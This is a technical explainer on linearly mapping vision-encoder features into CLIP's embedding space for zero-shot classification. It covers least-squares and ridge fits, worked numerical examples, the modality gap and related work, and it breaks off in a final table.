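# Linear stitching of image encoder features into CLIP embedding space

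## Image encoders, CLIP and model stitching

Linear stitching into CLIP space relates the output of a vision network to words, even if that network was trained without words. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers. CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, turns both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers in one shared space, where a user can measure how well a sentence fits a picture. If an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, h(z) = Wz + b) can carry the first encoder's numbers into CLIP's space, the same measurement works for that encoder too. The method combines research on vision models that learn from captions with research on model stitching, which connects part of one trained network to part of another through a small trained layer.

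### What an image encoder outputs

An image encoder is a function f that takes an image x and returns a fixed-length vector f(x), the image's features. The length depends on the architecture. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) lists 2,048 numbers for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 384 or 768 for the small and base sizes of the vision transformer (ViT). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and processes them as a sequence with one extra token that gathers information from all the patches. The final state of that token commonly serves as the image's vector. The individual coordinates have no predefined meaning, so two encoders can encode the same information about an image in quite different coordinates. What information they encode depends largely on their training.

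In a supervised ResNet, the encoder and a linear classifier on top of it learn together from labeled images to predict each image's category, most often one of the 1,000 in ImageNet. The classifier can then be removed and the encoder kept. Because the classifier is linear, training favors features that flat boundaries can separate by category.

DINO, the method that Caron and colleagues introduced, needs no labels. It works by matching different views of the same image:

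1. The program takes random crops of an image: two large ones that typically cover more than half of it, and several small ones.
2. A "student" network processes all the crops, and a "teacher" network of the same architecture processes only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a set of categories that have no meaning fixed in advance.
3. The loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution for one crop and the student's distribution for another. It is low when the student, given a small corner of a dog, produces the output that the teacher produces for most of the dog.
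4. Gradient descent updates the student alone. The teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's.

Such a scheme could collapse into giving every image the same output. DINO prevents this by applying two opposing operations to the teacher's output. Centring stops one category from dominating, and sharpening stops the distribution from becoming uniform. Researchers commonly test the features with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels on top of the frozen encoder. In 2021 a DINO ResNet-50 reached 75.3% on ImageNet with a linear probe, against 79.3% for a supervised ResNet-50. The features also encode spatial layout. A survey, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), reports that object outlines extracted from a DINO transformer's attention maps score 45.9 on the Jaccard index, which measures overlap with the true outlines, against 27.3 for a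 supervised transformer. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, keeps the view-matching objective, adds a second one in which the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden patches, and trains on far more images.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide a random 75% of an image's patches and give the encoder only the rest. A small decoder receives the encoded patches, plus placeholders for the hidden ones, and predicts the hidden pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on those pixels, and only the encoder is kept after training. This objective does not require features that a linear classifier could use. A large MAE transformer scored 73.5% under a linear probe, 81.0% when only the last transformer block was retrained, and 84.9% when the whole network was fine-tuned.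 Much of the information about categories is evidently present, but extracting it takes a non-linear step. An affine map cannot provide that step, so MAE is a natural hard case for linear stitching.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A linear projection at the end of each encoder maps its output to the same number of dimensions, and a normalisation step scales every vector to length 1. CLIP then compares vectors by their cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

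Training is contrastive: it asks which text belongs to which image. Take a batch of N pairs, with image vectors xᵢ and text vectors yᵢ. For image i, the model assigns text j the probability

exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ·yₖ/τ),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true partner, yᵢ. A mirror-image term does the same for each text over all the images, and the total averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right text among 32,767 wrong ones. The temperature τ, which the model also learns, ended at 1/100. At that setting a lead of only 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Small differences in angle decide the matter.

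CLIP can also classify images into categories for which it received no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the result through the text encoder, and assigns an image to the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. The template helps because bare names can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird) and because captions on the web are rarely single words. On ImageNet, this template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label. Averaging the text vectors from 80 templates, such as "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. Below, the text vector of a class usually means such an average.

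The best CLIP model of 2021 matched the original ResNet-50's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50. It did much worse at counting objects, reading satellite images and recognising German traffic signs. Any text vector taken from CLIP will also work better for some tasks than others.

Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Each text vector replaces one row of the weight matrix that a supervised network would have learned from labels. This equivalence makes it possible to attach CLIP's text encoder to a different image encoder.

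### The modality gap

CLIP places a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" some distance apart in its embedding space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that images and texts occupy two separate regions of this space, and named the offset between them the modality gap. They measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the gap was 0.82, which is large given that every vector has length 1.

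Liang and colleagues attribute the modality gap to both initialization and contrastive training. A deep network with random weights maps its inputs into a narrow cone (any two outputs of an untrained ResNet have an average cosine similarity of 0.99), and two networks with different random weights produce different cones, so the gap exists before training begins. Contrastive training then fails to close it. To separate the two causes, they trained one small CLIP model from an ordinary initialization, where the gap was 1.19, and another from an initialization adjusted to reduce the gap to 0.04. After training, the gaps were 1.30 and 0.75, so both the initialization and the loss contribute. Other researchers blame mismatched pairs, insufficient training, or captions that contain less information than their images. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists these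 competing explanations, and the question is not settled.

The gap's shape matters more for classification than its cause. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that, under certain conditions, contrastive training ends with a gap vector g that is the same for every image–text pair and perpendicular to the differences among the texts. Moving every text vector yⱼ by αg changes its squared distance from an image x by α²|g|² − 2αg·(x − yⱼ). If g is perpendicular to the differences among the texts, g·yⱼ is the same for every label, so all the distances change equally and the nearest label stays the nearest. Such a gap lowers every image–text similarity without changing the ranking.

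Real gaps fit this picture only approximately. Chowers and colleagues remove the part of g that lies along the texts' own directions before closing the gap, and accuracy then holds steady while predictions become more robust to noise. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) describes a plain linear correction that moves the two averages together, and accuracy eventually falls across ten datasets. The part of g that Chowers and colleagues remove could explain the difference, since shifting along it would favour the same labels for every image. The size of the gap is also a poor predictor of performance. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, but zero-shot performance changes non-monotonically. It is therefore safest to interpret an image–text similarity relative to the same image's similarity to other texts.

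### Model stitching

Stitching began as a way to test whether two separately trained networks hold the same information in different coordinates. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) cut AlexNet, a convolutional network, after one of its layers. They replaced the lower part with the lower part of another network and joined the two with a "stitching layer" of linear filters. They trained only the stitching layer, using labelled ImageNet images. Without it, the hybrid's error was above 99%. With it, a join after the first convolutional layer gave 43% error, the same as the intact AlexNet. Error rose when the join was at a higher layer. After the fifth convolutional layer, it was 50% if the lower part came from another ImageNet network and 65% if it came from a network trained to recognise places. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded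 that early layers are generic and late ones are specific to their task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, defined a formal measure of how well a representation can be stitched into another network. Let r be the representation under study, A the receiving network, and S a family of permitted stitching layers. The stitching penalty is the lowest loss that the upper layers of A reach when fed s(r(x)), over all s in S, minus the loss of A on its own. S must be simple, because a powerful stitching layer could learn the task by itself and make any representation look good. As a check, they stitched in an untrained network and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. They then stitched ResNet-50s trained by self-supervised methods, including DINO, to a supervised ResNet-50, which worked at every layer with a penalty of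 at most about 5%. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, doubt that a low penalty always means that two representations are alike.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó et al., 2021) compares two ways to train the stitching layer. Direct matching uses only the two networks' activations and fits a linear map from one set to the other by least squares. Task loss matching passes the stitched activations through the receiving network's upper layers and adjusts the map to make the final output correct. The paper tested pairs of small convolutional networks that had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights. On ResNet-20, task loss matching came close to the receiving network's own accuracy, while direct matching did clearly worse and failed altogether at several layers. Direct matching can fail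 because a map with a small average error can still be wrong in the few directions that the later layers depend on.

### When the target is CLIP space

Stitching into CLIP maps the source encoder's features into the final embedding space of CLIP's image encoder, so no later layers process them. CLIP's text vectors replace the receiving network's classification head. An image x gets the label c with the highest cos(h(f(x)), t_c), where f is the source encoder, h is the linear map, and t_c is the text vector of class c. The classifier can be changed by writing new text for the classes.

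The missing layers also affect how one can fit the map. Without an upper network to pass a task loss through, direct matching is the obvious method. It needs only unlabelled images that both encoders process. Direct matching performed poorly in the experiments of Csiszárik and colleagues, but this may matter less here, because an error in CLIP space affects only a cosine comparison instead of passing through many non-linear steps, as an error at a middle layer does. The error can still do harm if it lies along the directions that separate one text vector from another.

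Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, combined the two lines of work. They took encoders of varied architecture and training, most of them about a third the size of the target CLIP model (a ViT-B/16), and fitted one affine map per encoder on ImageNet's training images. They kept the map affine because a more flexible function might change the meaning of the features, which is also why Bansal and colleagues had kept theirs simple. In an early demonstration, they ranked ImageNet's classes by how closely the mapped features of a DINO ResNet matched the phrase "in a tree". The top classes were things that often appear in trees, and the best-matching images within those classes showed the tree prominently. These examples were selected, so they illustrate the method more than they test it.

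This kind of text access lets someone check an encoder for a concept by typing its name, whereas earlier methods required a set of example images for each concept. It also gives a small or specialised encoder an open-ended vocabulary without requiring the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train CLIP.

The 2023 method is still used. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fits the same kind of affine map to describe a classifier's decisions in words, by comparing the mapped features with a set of candidate descriptions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits maps from the vision model into CLIP space and back.

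## Fitting the affine map by least squares

Fitting the map is ordinary linear regression with several hundred outputs. The source encoder's features are the inputs, and CLIP's image vectors for the same images are the targets. CLIP's text encoder is used only after the fit.

### From images to feature pairs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each unlabelled image xᵢ through the frozen source encoder to get zᵢ, and through CLIP's frozen image encoder to get yᵢ. Each encoder applies its own resizing and colour normalisation.
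2. Store the pairs (zᵢ, yᵢ). Neither encoder changes during the fit, so one pass over the images is enough. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with 2,048 source numbers and 512 CLIP numbers per image, the pairs take up about 13 gigabytes in single precision.
3. Multiply each set of vectors by a constant so that both have the same variance.
4. Find the matrix W and the shift b that minimise the mean squared error

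L(W, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Wzᵢ + b − yᵢ|².

The k-th row of W and the k-th entry of b affect only the k-th coordinate of the prediction, so the problem splits into separate regressions, one for each coordinate of CLIP space, that share the same inputs. A 512-dimensional CLIP space gives 512 regressions.

### The closed-form solution

The minimum has an exact formula. Write z̄ for the average source vector and ȳ for the average CLIP vector. For any fixed W, the derivative of L with respect to b is zero when

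b = ȳ − Wz̄.

The best shift therefore makes the average mapped feature equal to the average CLIP image vector, so the mapped features also have CLIP's modality gap.

Substituting this b leaves a problem in the centred vectors z̃ᵢ = zᵢ − z̄ and ỹᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ, namely to minimise (1/n) Σᵢ |Wz̃ᵢ − ỹᵢ|². Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives W S_zz = S_yz, and hence

W = S_yz S_zz⁻¹.

Here S_zz = (1/n) Σᵢ z̃ᵢz̃ᵢᵀ is the covariance matrix of the source features, and S_yz = (1/n) Σᵢ ỹᵢz̃ᵢᵀ contains the covariance of every CLIP coordinate with every source coordinate. The factor S_zz⁻¹ corrects for correlation among the source coordinates, so the fit doesn't double-count signal that they share. A program can accumulate both matrices and the two averages as the images pass through the encoders, without storing the individual pairs.

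The inverse does not exist if some source coordinate is constant or is an exact linear combination of others. If a coordinate is nearly such a combination, the inverse exists but contains huge entries, and small accidents of the sample produce large weights. Ridge regression deals with both cases by adding a penalty λ|W|² to the loss, where |W|² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The solution becomes

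W = S_yz (S_zz + λI)⁻¹,

with b = ȳ − Wz̄ as before, since the penalty does not apply to b. The effect is easiest to see along the principal directions of the source features, the perpendicular axes along which they vary independently. In a direction with variance s, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s/(s + λ). Directions with much more variance than λ hardly change, and directions with much less almost vanish from the map.

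### Four images worked by hand

Suppose that both encoders output two numbers, and that four images give the source features and CLIP vectors in the first two columns below.

| Source features z | CLIP vector y | Prediction h(z) | Residual y − h(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (−0.5, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |

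The source features average (0, 0) and the CLIP vectors average (1, 1), so b = (1, 1). The centred CLIP vectors are (2, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1). Each source coordinate has variance 0.5 and their covariance is zero, so S_zz = 0.5·I and its inverse is 2·I.

That leaves four covariances:

- first CLIP coordinate with z₁: (2·1 + (−1)·(−1))/4 = 0.75
- first CLIP coordinate with z₂: ((−1)·(−1))/4 = 0.25
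- second CLIP coordinate with z₁: 0
- second CLIP coordinate with z₂: (1·1 + (−1)·(−1))/4 = 0.5

Doubling them gives the rows of W, (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the map

h(z) = (1 + 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, 1 + z₂).

The last two columns of the table list its predictions and residuals. The second coordinate fits exactly. The first is off by 0.5 for every example, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The residuals sum to zero and have no covariance with z₁ or z₂, as they must at a least-squares minimum, because otherwise changing b or W would reduce the error.

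No affine map can do better here, because an affine map sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their predictions. The first and third source vectors have the midpoint (0, 0), and so do the second and fourth, so both pairs of predictions must share a midpoint. CLIP's vectors for the two pairs have different midpoints, (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 1). Least squares puts the shared midpoint halfway between them and spreads the error evenly. A map with squared terms could remove this error, since the first coordinate of the residual equals 0.5(z₁² − z₂²) on all four images.

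With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.5, the factor s/(s + λ) is one half in every direction. The rows of W shrink to (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0.5), b stays at (1, 1), and the mean squared error rises from 0.25 to about 0.69. Ridge always raises the error on the images used for the fit, but it helps on new images when the sample is too small to determine every coefficient.

### The 2023 recipe and variance rescaling

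Moayeri and colleagues did not use the closed form. They trained W and b as a single linear layer by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of images. The settings were:

- **Target:** the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16.
- **Images:** the training set of ImageNet-1K, though about a fifth of it proved to be enough.
- **Optimiser:** a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, for 6 epochs (passes over the data).
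- **Scale:** features multiplied by a constant so that their entries have variance 4.5.

Weight decay is equivalent to a ridge penalty, and here the penalty is light. The learning rate follows a cosine schedule with its length set to 200. If the schedule advances once per epoch, as is usual, the rate falls by only about 0.2% in 6 epochs, so it is effectively constant.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* reuses the 2023 weights where they are public and otherwise trains with the same settings, using 20% of ImageNet-1K. In *Zoom-shot*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2024) switched the optimiser to Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and trained for one epoch. They added loss terms but kept the squared error, and still rescaled both spaces to a variance of 4.5.

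Rescaling the source features does not change the predictions of an exact least-squares fit, because if every source vector becomes c times as long, the best W becomes 1/c times as large. Rescaling matters because of how the optimiser reaches the minimum. Moayeri and colleagues call it crucial because some encoders output features with very low variance, which harms the precision of the computation. The step size of gradient descent is another reason, and probably a more important one. Along a principal direction with variance s, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error in W by (1 − 2ηs) at each step, so the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/s. At the same learning rate, an encoder whose features have variance 0.01 needs about 450 times as many steps as one whose features have variance 4.5. If s is too large, the factor falls below −1 and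 the error grows at each step. A common variance lets many encoders use the same learning rate and the same λ. Without it, a penalty of λ = 0.1 halves a coefficient in a direction with variance 0.1 but reduces it by only 2% where the variance is 4.5.

The right constant follows from one line of algebra. Multiplying features by c multiplies their variance v by c². To reach a target variance T, c²v must equal T, so

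c = √(T/v).

Shipard and colleagues print the fraction inverted, as √(v/T). That factor gives a new variance of v²/T, which is further from the target than v was, unless v already equals T. In the four-image example, the eight source numbers have variance 0.5. The correct factor, √(4.5/0.5) = 3, raises the variance to the target of 4.5, but the printed factor, 1/3, lowers it to about 0.06. The formula is probably a misprint, since the stated aim is for both spaces to have the target variance.

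A user must also undo the scaling or apply it consistently. If the fit used az for z and cy for y and returned W′ and b′, the map for the original features is W = (a/c)W′ and b = b′/c. Dividing by c is optional before a cosine comparison, because cosine similarity does not depend on length, but only if c is a single number for the whole space. Rescaling each CLIP coordinate by its own constant would change the angles between vectors, so a user would have to reverse it before comparing them with text.

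Rescaling the features by a single number doesn't change the ratio between the largest and smallest principal variances, so the directions with little variance still converge last. Stopping early therefore acts much like ridge regularization, but it can also underfit. With 1% of ImageNet and a small MobileNetV3 as the source encoder, Shipard and colleagues raised the 2023 method's average zero-shot accuracy from 15.6% to 22.3% by training for 120 epochs instead of 6. The closed-form solution requires one matrix inversion and no choice of when to stop.

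### How many numbers the map contains

A map from d_s source dimensions to d_t CLIP dimensions has d_s × d_t weights and d_t shifts. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and a 512-dimensional CLIP space, the map has 2,048 × 512 + 512 = 1,049,088 parameters, about 4% of the number in the ResNet. For a small vision transformer (ViT-S) with 384 features, the map has 384 × 512 + 512 = 197,120 parameters.

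Even a map with a million parameters is unlikely to memorise much of ImageNet's training set, because each CLIP coordinate has its own regression with only 2,049 unknowns, or 385 for the ViT-S. That set has more than 600 images per unknown in the first case and more than 3,000 in the second.

Applying the map takes a single matrix multiplication, which is negligible compute compared with running the encoder. Whether the map saves time depends on whether the source encoder has to run anyway. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, used such maps to find the concepts in a test set without running CLIP on it. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, running a ResNet-101 and mapping its features took 105 seconds, while running CLIP took 36. The map was still worthwhile because their application needed the ResNet's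 predictions anyway.

### When the source is narrower than CLIP space

Wz is a linear combination of the d_s columns of W, so the mapped features of a ViT-S (d_s = 384) lie in an affine subspace of at most 384 dimensions inside the 512-dimensional CLIP space, however many images the fit uses. The mapped features have the same value for every image along at least 128 directions perpendicular to that subspace. If the CLIP embeddings of two kinds of picture differ only along those directions, the mapped features cannot distinguish them.

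The rank limit alone need not make the fit much worse. Least squares can place the flat region where CLIP's image vectors vary most, losing only the 128 directions in which they vary least. Moayeri and colleagues note that the effective dimension of such feature spaces is fairly low, because many coordinates are close to linear combinations of others. But a narrow source also gives each regression fewer inputs, which they offer as the reason vision transformers are harder to map than ResNets. They call the regression "under-determined" in this case, although it is overdetermined in the usual sense, with thousands of images per unknown. Even so, 384 inputs may not contain enough linear information to predict 512 outputs.

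Abbasishahkoo and colleagues repeat the warning about narrow sources. They also report R², the share of the variance in the target vectors that the map predicts, for three source encoders and two targets, CLIP and SigLIP. SigLIP is an image–text model similar to CLIP, but it has a different training loss and an embedding space with more dimensions.

| Source encoder and images | Source dimensions | R² into CLIP (512) | R² into SigLIP (768) |
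|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

These figures give the warning little support. The ResNet-18's score falls by 0.05 when the target becomes wider than the source, but the DenseNet-121's falls by 0.04 even though it has more features than SigLIP. The widest source has the lowest scores, presumably because ImageNet's images are more varied than those of the two CIFAR sets, which contain tiny pictures from 10 and 100 classes. Each encoder had a different image set, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of width.

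A wide source has the opposite problem, because a matrix from 2,048 dimensions to 512 sends at least 1,536 independent directions to zero. Two images whose ResNet-50 features differ only along those directions receive identical mapped features. They therefore have the same similarity score with any text, even if the ResNet's own classifier distinguishes them.

### The reverse map

One could also map CLIP's text vectors into the source encoder's space. Moayeri and colleagues tried this and found it less effective, possibly because CLIP space has fewer dimensions than most of the spaces they studied. By the same rank argument, when 512 inputs must predict the 2,048 outputs of a ResNet-50, the predictions cannot vary in at least 1,536 directions. When they passed mapped features to the target model's own classifier, maps into CLIP retained much of the target's accuracy, while maps out of CLIP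 retained less.

Width cannot be the whole explanation. CLIP was also the only model they compared that had not been trained on ImageNet, the dataset they used to test the classifiers. Shipard and colleagues also found that mapping the text instead of the image features lowered accuracy even when the widths matched. With a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, as CLIP does, average accuracy over nine datasets was 32.9% with the image features mapped into CLIP space and 23.6% with the text mapped out of it. For DINOv2 the drop was much smaller, from 50.9% to 48.6%. Shipard and colleagues attribute the drop to the modality gap, because a reverse map learns mostly from image vectors and can fit those well but still map text poorly. An extra loss term gave their own reverse map some exposure to text, so a map trained only on images may well do worse.

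The reverse regression also differs from the inverse of the forward map. In the four-image example, solving h(z) = y for the first source coordinate gives z₁ = (2/3)(y₁ − 1) − (1/3)(y₂ − 1). Regressing z₁ on the CLIP vectors gives coefficients of smaller magnitude, 6/11 and −3/11. The sum of squared errors over the four images is 0.44 for the inverse and 0.36 for the regression. Using the inverse attributes all variation in the CLIP vectors to the source features, including the part those features do not account for. The regression discounts that part.

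In real feature spaces the difference can be dramatic. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* maps features into CLIP space, erases a concept there, and maps the result back, either with a pseudoinverse of W (the closest thing to an inverse when W has none) or with a separately fitted reverse map. A linear scorer, trained to output 1 for images with wheels and 0 for images without, then measures how much of the concept remains. On images that contain wheels but no ears, the score starts at about 0.92:

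- Erasing "ears" should leave it alone. It ends at 0.84 with the fitted map and −0.16 with the pseudoinverse.
- Erasing "wheels" should bring it close to 0. It ends at 0.79 with the fitted map and 10.6 with the pseudoinverse.

A pseudoinverse of W divides each direction by how strongly W transmits it, so it greatly enlarges edits along weakly transmitted directions. The fitted map is more stable, but a score of 0.79 after erasing wheels means that most of the concept remained after mapping.

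*CAST* (2026) fits a linear map in closed form from CLIP's text embeddings, rather than image vectors, to the weights of a classifier, in order to add classes for which the classifier had no training images. The paper's error bound for the classes used in the fit shrinks with the square root of the gap between CLIP's contrastive loss and its minimum. Extending the result to unseen classes requires the stronger assumption that each semantic property corresponds to a fixed direction in both spaces.

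### Which vectors to pair

The first step is to choose which vector represents the image in each space. For the source space, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used the output of the penultimate layer, which is the input to the network's own classifier. Vision transformers offer more options. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* that the final representation may be the class token (the extra token that gathers information from the patches), an average over all tokens, or an average of class tokens from several layers. A map fitted to one of these does not transfer to another, because the vectors have different statistics.

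If it is unclear whether to use the class token or the averaged patches, the two can be joined into one longer vector. The larger regression includes both smaller ones as special cases, so its error on the training images cannot be higher than theirs. For a ViT-S, joining them also doubles the vector's width to 768, which raises the limit on the map's rank. However, the map then has twice as many weights, and the source vector no longer matches the one the encoder's own classifier uses.

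The regression targets can be raw CLIP image vectors or vectors scaled to length 1. The 2023 objective uses CLIP's raw output, apart from the common rescaling. With raw targets, an image whose CLIP vector is twice as long counts four times as much for the same error in angle, although the later cosine comparison ignores length. Unit-length targets remove this weighting. If θ is the angle between the prediction h and a unit target, the squared error is |h|² + 1 − 2|h|cos θ. For a fixed angle below 90°, this is smallest when |h| = cos θ, where it equals sin²θ and so depends only on the angle. The fitted predictions will usually be shorter than 1 because regression averages over everything it cannot predict, so they need rescaling before any comparison that assumes unit length. Balasubramanian and colleagues minimise cosine distance directly, which makes the target's length irrelevant but loses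 the closed-form solution.

The vectors can also be centred after the fit. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* fits the map to raw CLIP vectors, then subtracts the average image vector from image vectors and the average text vector from text vectors, and scales the results to length 1. This makes b redundant for mapped features because, on the images used for the fit, h(z) − ȳ equals W(z − z̄).

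### Why the map stays affine

An affine map suits this task for the same reason as any simple stitching layer: it can only reweight, mix and shift the source features, whereas a deep network in place of W could compute new nonlinear features from them.

Linearity also makes it possible to see which parts of an image contributed to a match, because an affine map gives the same result whether it is applied to the average of the patch vectors or to each patch before averaging. Balasubramanian and colleagues use the same property to split a transformer's output into a sum of contributions from its attention heads and other components, and to map each contribution into CLIP space. For DeiT, a supervised vision transformer, they found that one shared linear map reached an average cosine distance of 0.23 from CLIP's image vectors, while separate linear maps for the components reached 0.18. Some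 of the information needed to predict CLIP's vectors is evidently present inside the network but harder to recover once the components have been added together.

Least squares does not limit how much the affine map distorts a representation, although Moayeri and colleagues write that their map "minimally changes the content." In the four-image example, the source directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and equally long. W turns them into (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), which are 63° apart, and the first is about a third longer than the second. The distortion can be far greater in high dimensions. The fit may amplify a faint direction because CLIP's vectors vary strongly along it, and suppress a direction that dominates the source encoder's decisions.

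## How a text label acts on mapped features

The least-squares fit uses no text, and its outputs stay on the image side of the modality gap. Text labels still work because CLIP compares images by their components along a text vector, so the image and text vectors don't have to coincide. Contrastive training makes an image's component along "a photo of a dog" larger the better the phrase fits the picture. A map that predicts an image's whole CLIP vector therefore also predicts its component along any text vector, including vectors for text written after the fit.

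### Each label becomes a linear classifier

Let t be the text vector of a label, scaled to length 1. Its dot product with the mapped features is

t·h(z) = t·(Wz + b) = (Wᵀt)·z + b·t.

Each label becomes a linear function of the source encoder's features, with one weight per feature, given by Wᵀt, and a single intercept, b·t. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes CLIP's text vectors as linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings. Multiplying these vectors by Wᵀ turns them into probes on the source features.

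Cosine similarity doesn't change which class wins, because it divides all of an image's scores by the same length |h(z)|. Zero-shot classification after mapping is therefore exactly linear in z. The boundary between classes a and c is the flat surface where

(Wᵀ(t_a − t_c))·z + b·(t_a − t_c) = 0.

A user can compute Wᵀt and b·t once for each label and then classify images without computing h(z) at all.

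### The same weights from CLIP's scores

One could also skip the map and train a predictor for a single label. CLIP gives image i the score sᵢ = yᵢ·t, and a regression of these scores on the source features has the coefficients

w = S_zz⁻¹ (1/n) Σᵢ z̃ᵢs̃ᵢ,

where s̃ᵢ is the score minus its average. Since s̃ᵢ = ỹᵢᵀt, the sum equals S_yzᵀt, and so

w = S_zz⁻¹S_yzᵀt = (S_yz S_zz⁻¹)ᵀt = Wᵀt.

The intercepts are also equal, since s̄ − w·z̄ = (ȳ − Wz̄)·t = b·t. Mapping the features and then taking their dot product with the text embedding t therefore gives the same score as regressing CLIP's image–text score directly on the source features.

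The four-image example confirms this. Take t = (0.6, 0.8). With the rows of W equal to (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and b = (1, 1), the first route gives

Wᵀt = (1.5·0.6 + 0·0.8, 0.5·0.6 + 1·0.8) = (0.9, 1.1) and b·t = 1.4.

The second route starts from CLIP's scores for the four images, which are 2.6, 2.2, 0.8 and 0 and average 1.4. Their covariance is (2.6 − 0.8)/4 = 0.45 with z₁ and (2.2 − 0)/4 = 0.55 with z₂. The two source coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 gives the coefficients 0.9 and 1.1. The source features average zero, so the intercept is the average score, 1.4.

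The equivalence also holds with a ridge penalty, since S_zz + λI replaces S_zz in both formulas. It holds at every step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which Moayeri and colleagues used, if both regressions start from matching weights and process the same batches. It does not hold under Adam, which Shipard and colleagues used, because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately. If the targets are unit-length CLIP vectors, yᵢ·t is CLIP's cosine similarity. If they are raw CLIP vectors, yᵢ·t is that similarity multiplied by the vector's length.

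The stitched classifier is thus a linear imitation of CLIP's scores, learned without labels. Where CLIP wrongly gives a wolf a high score for "dog", the regression is trained to reproduce that score, and does so as far as the source features allow. Its error in reproducing CLIP's score for a label is t·(y − h(z)), the part of the residual that lies along the text vector t. For a choice between classes a and c, the relevant error is the part along t_a − t_c. Two breeds of dog have similar text vectors, so this difference is short, and a map that predicts most of the variance in CLIP space can still predict little of the variance along it.

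*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) takes the second route directly. It fits one vector per concept on a classifier's features, so that the vector's cosine similarity with each image matches CLIP's similarity between that image and the concept's description. Minimizing the plain squared error between the two similarities did not reliably produce good vectors, because cosines in the two spaces have different averages and spreads, so *LG-CAV* rescales CLIP's values first. An affine map doesn't need this step, because b·t sets the average score and the length of Wᵀt sets the spread. *CEIR* (2023) also takes the second route, training a linear layer with one output per concept to follow CLIP's similarities over a set of images. Both methods need a new fit for each new concept, whereas one affine map covers every text.

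### Offsets between images and text

Adding the same vector g to every text vector changes the score of label c to t_c·h(z) + g·h(z). The second term depends on the image but not on the label, so it can change how images rank for a given label but not how labels rank for a given image. The table shows this for the four images, with an exaggerated offset of g = (2, 0).

| Image | CLIP's score y·t | Mapped score h(z)·t | Mapped score with offset h(z)·(t + g) | Cosine of h(z) and t |
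|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.60 |

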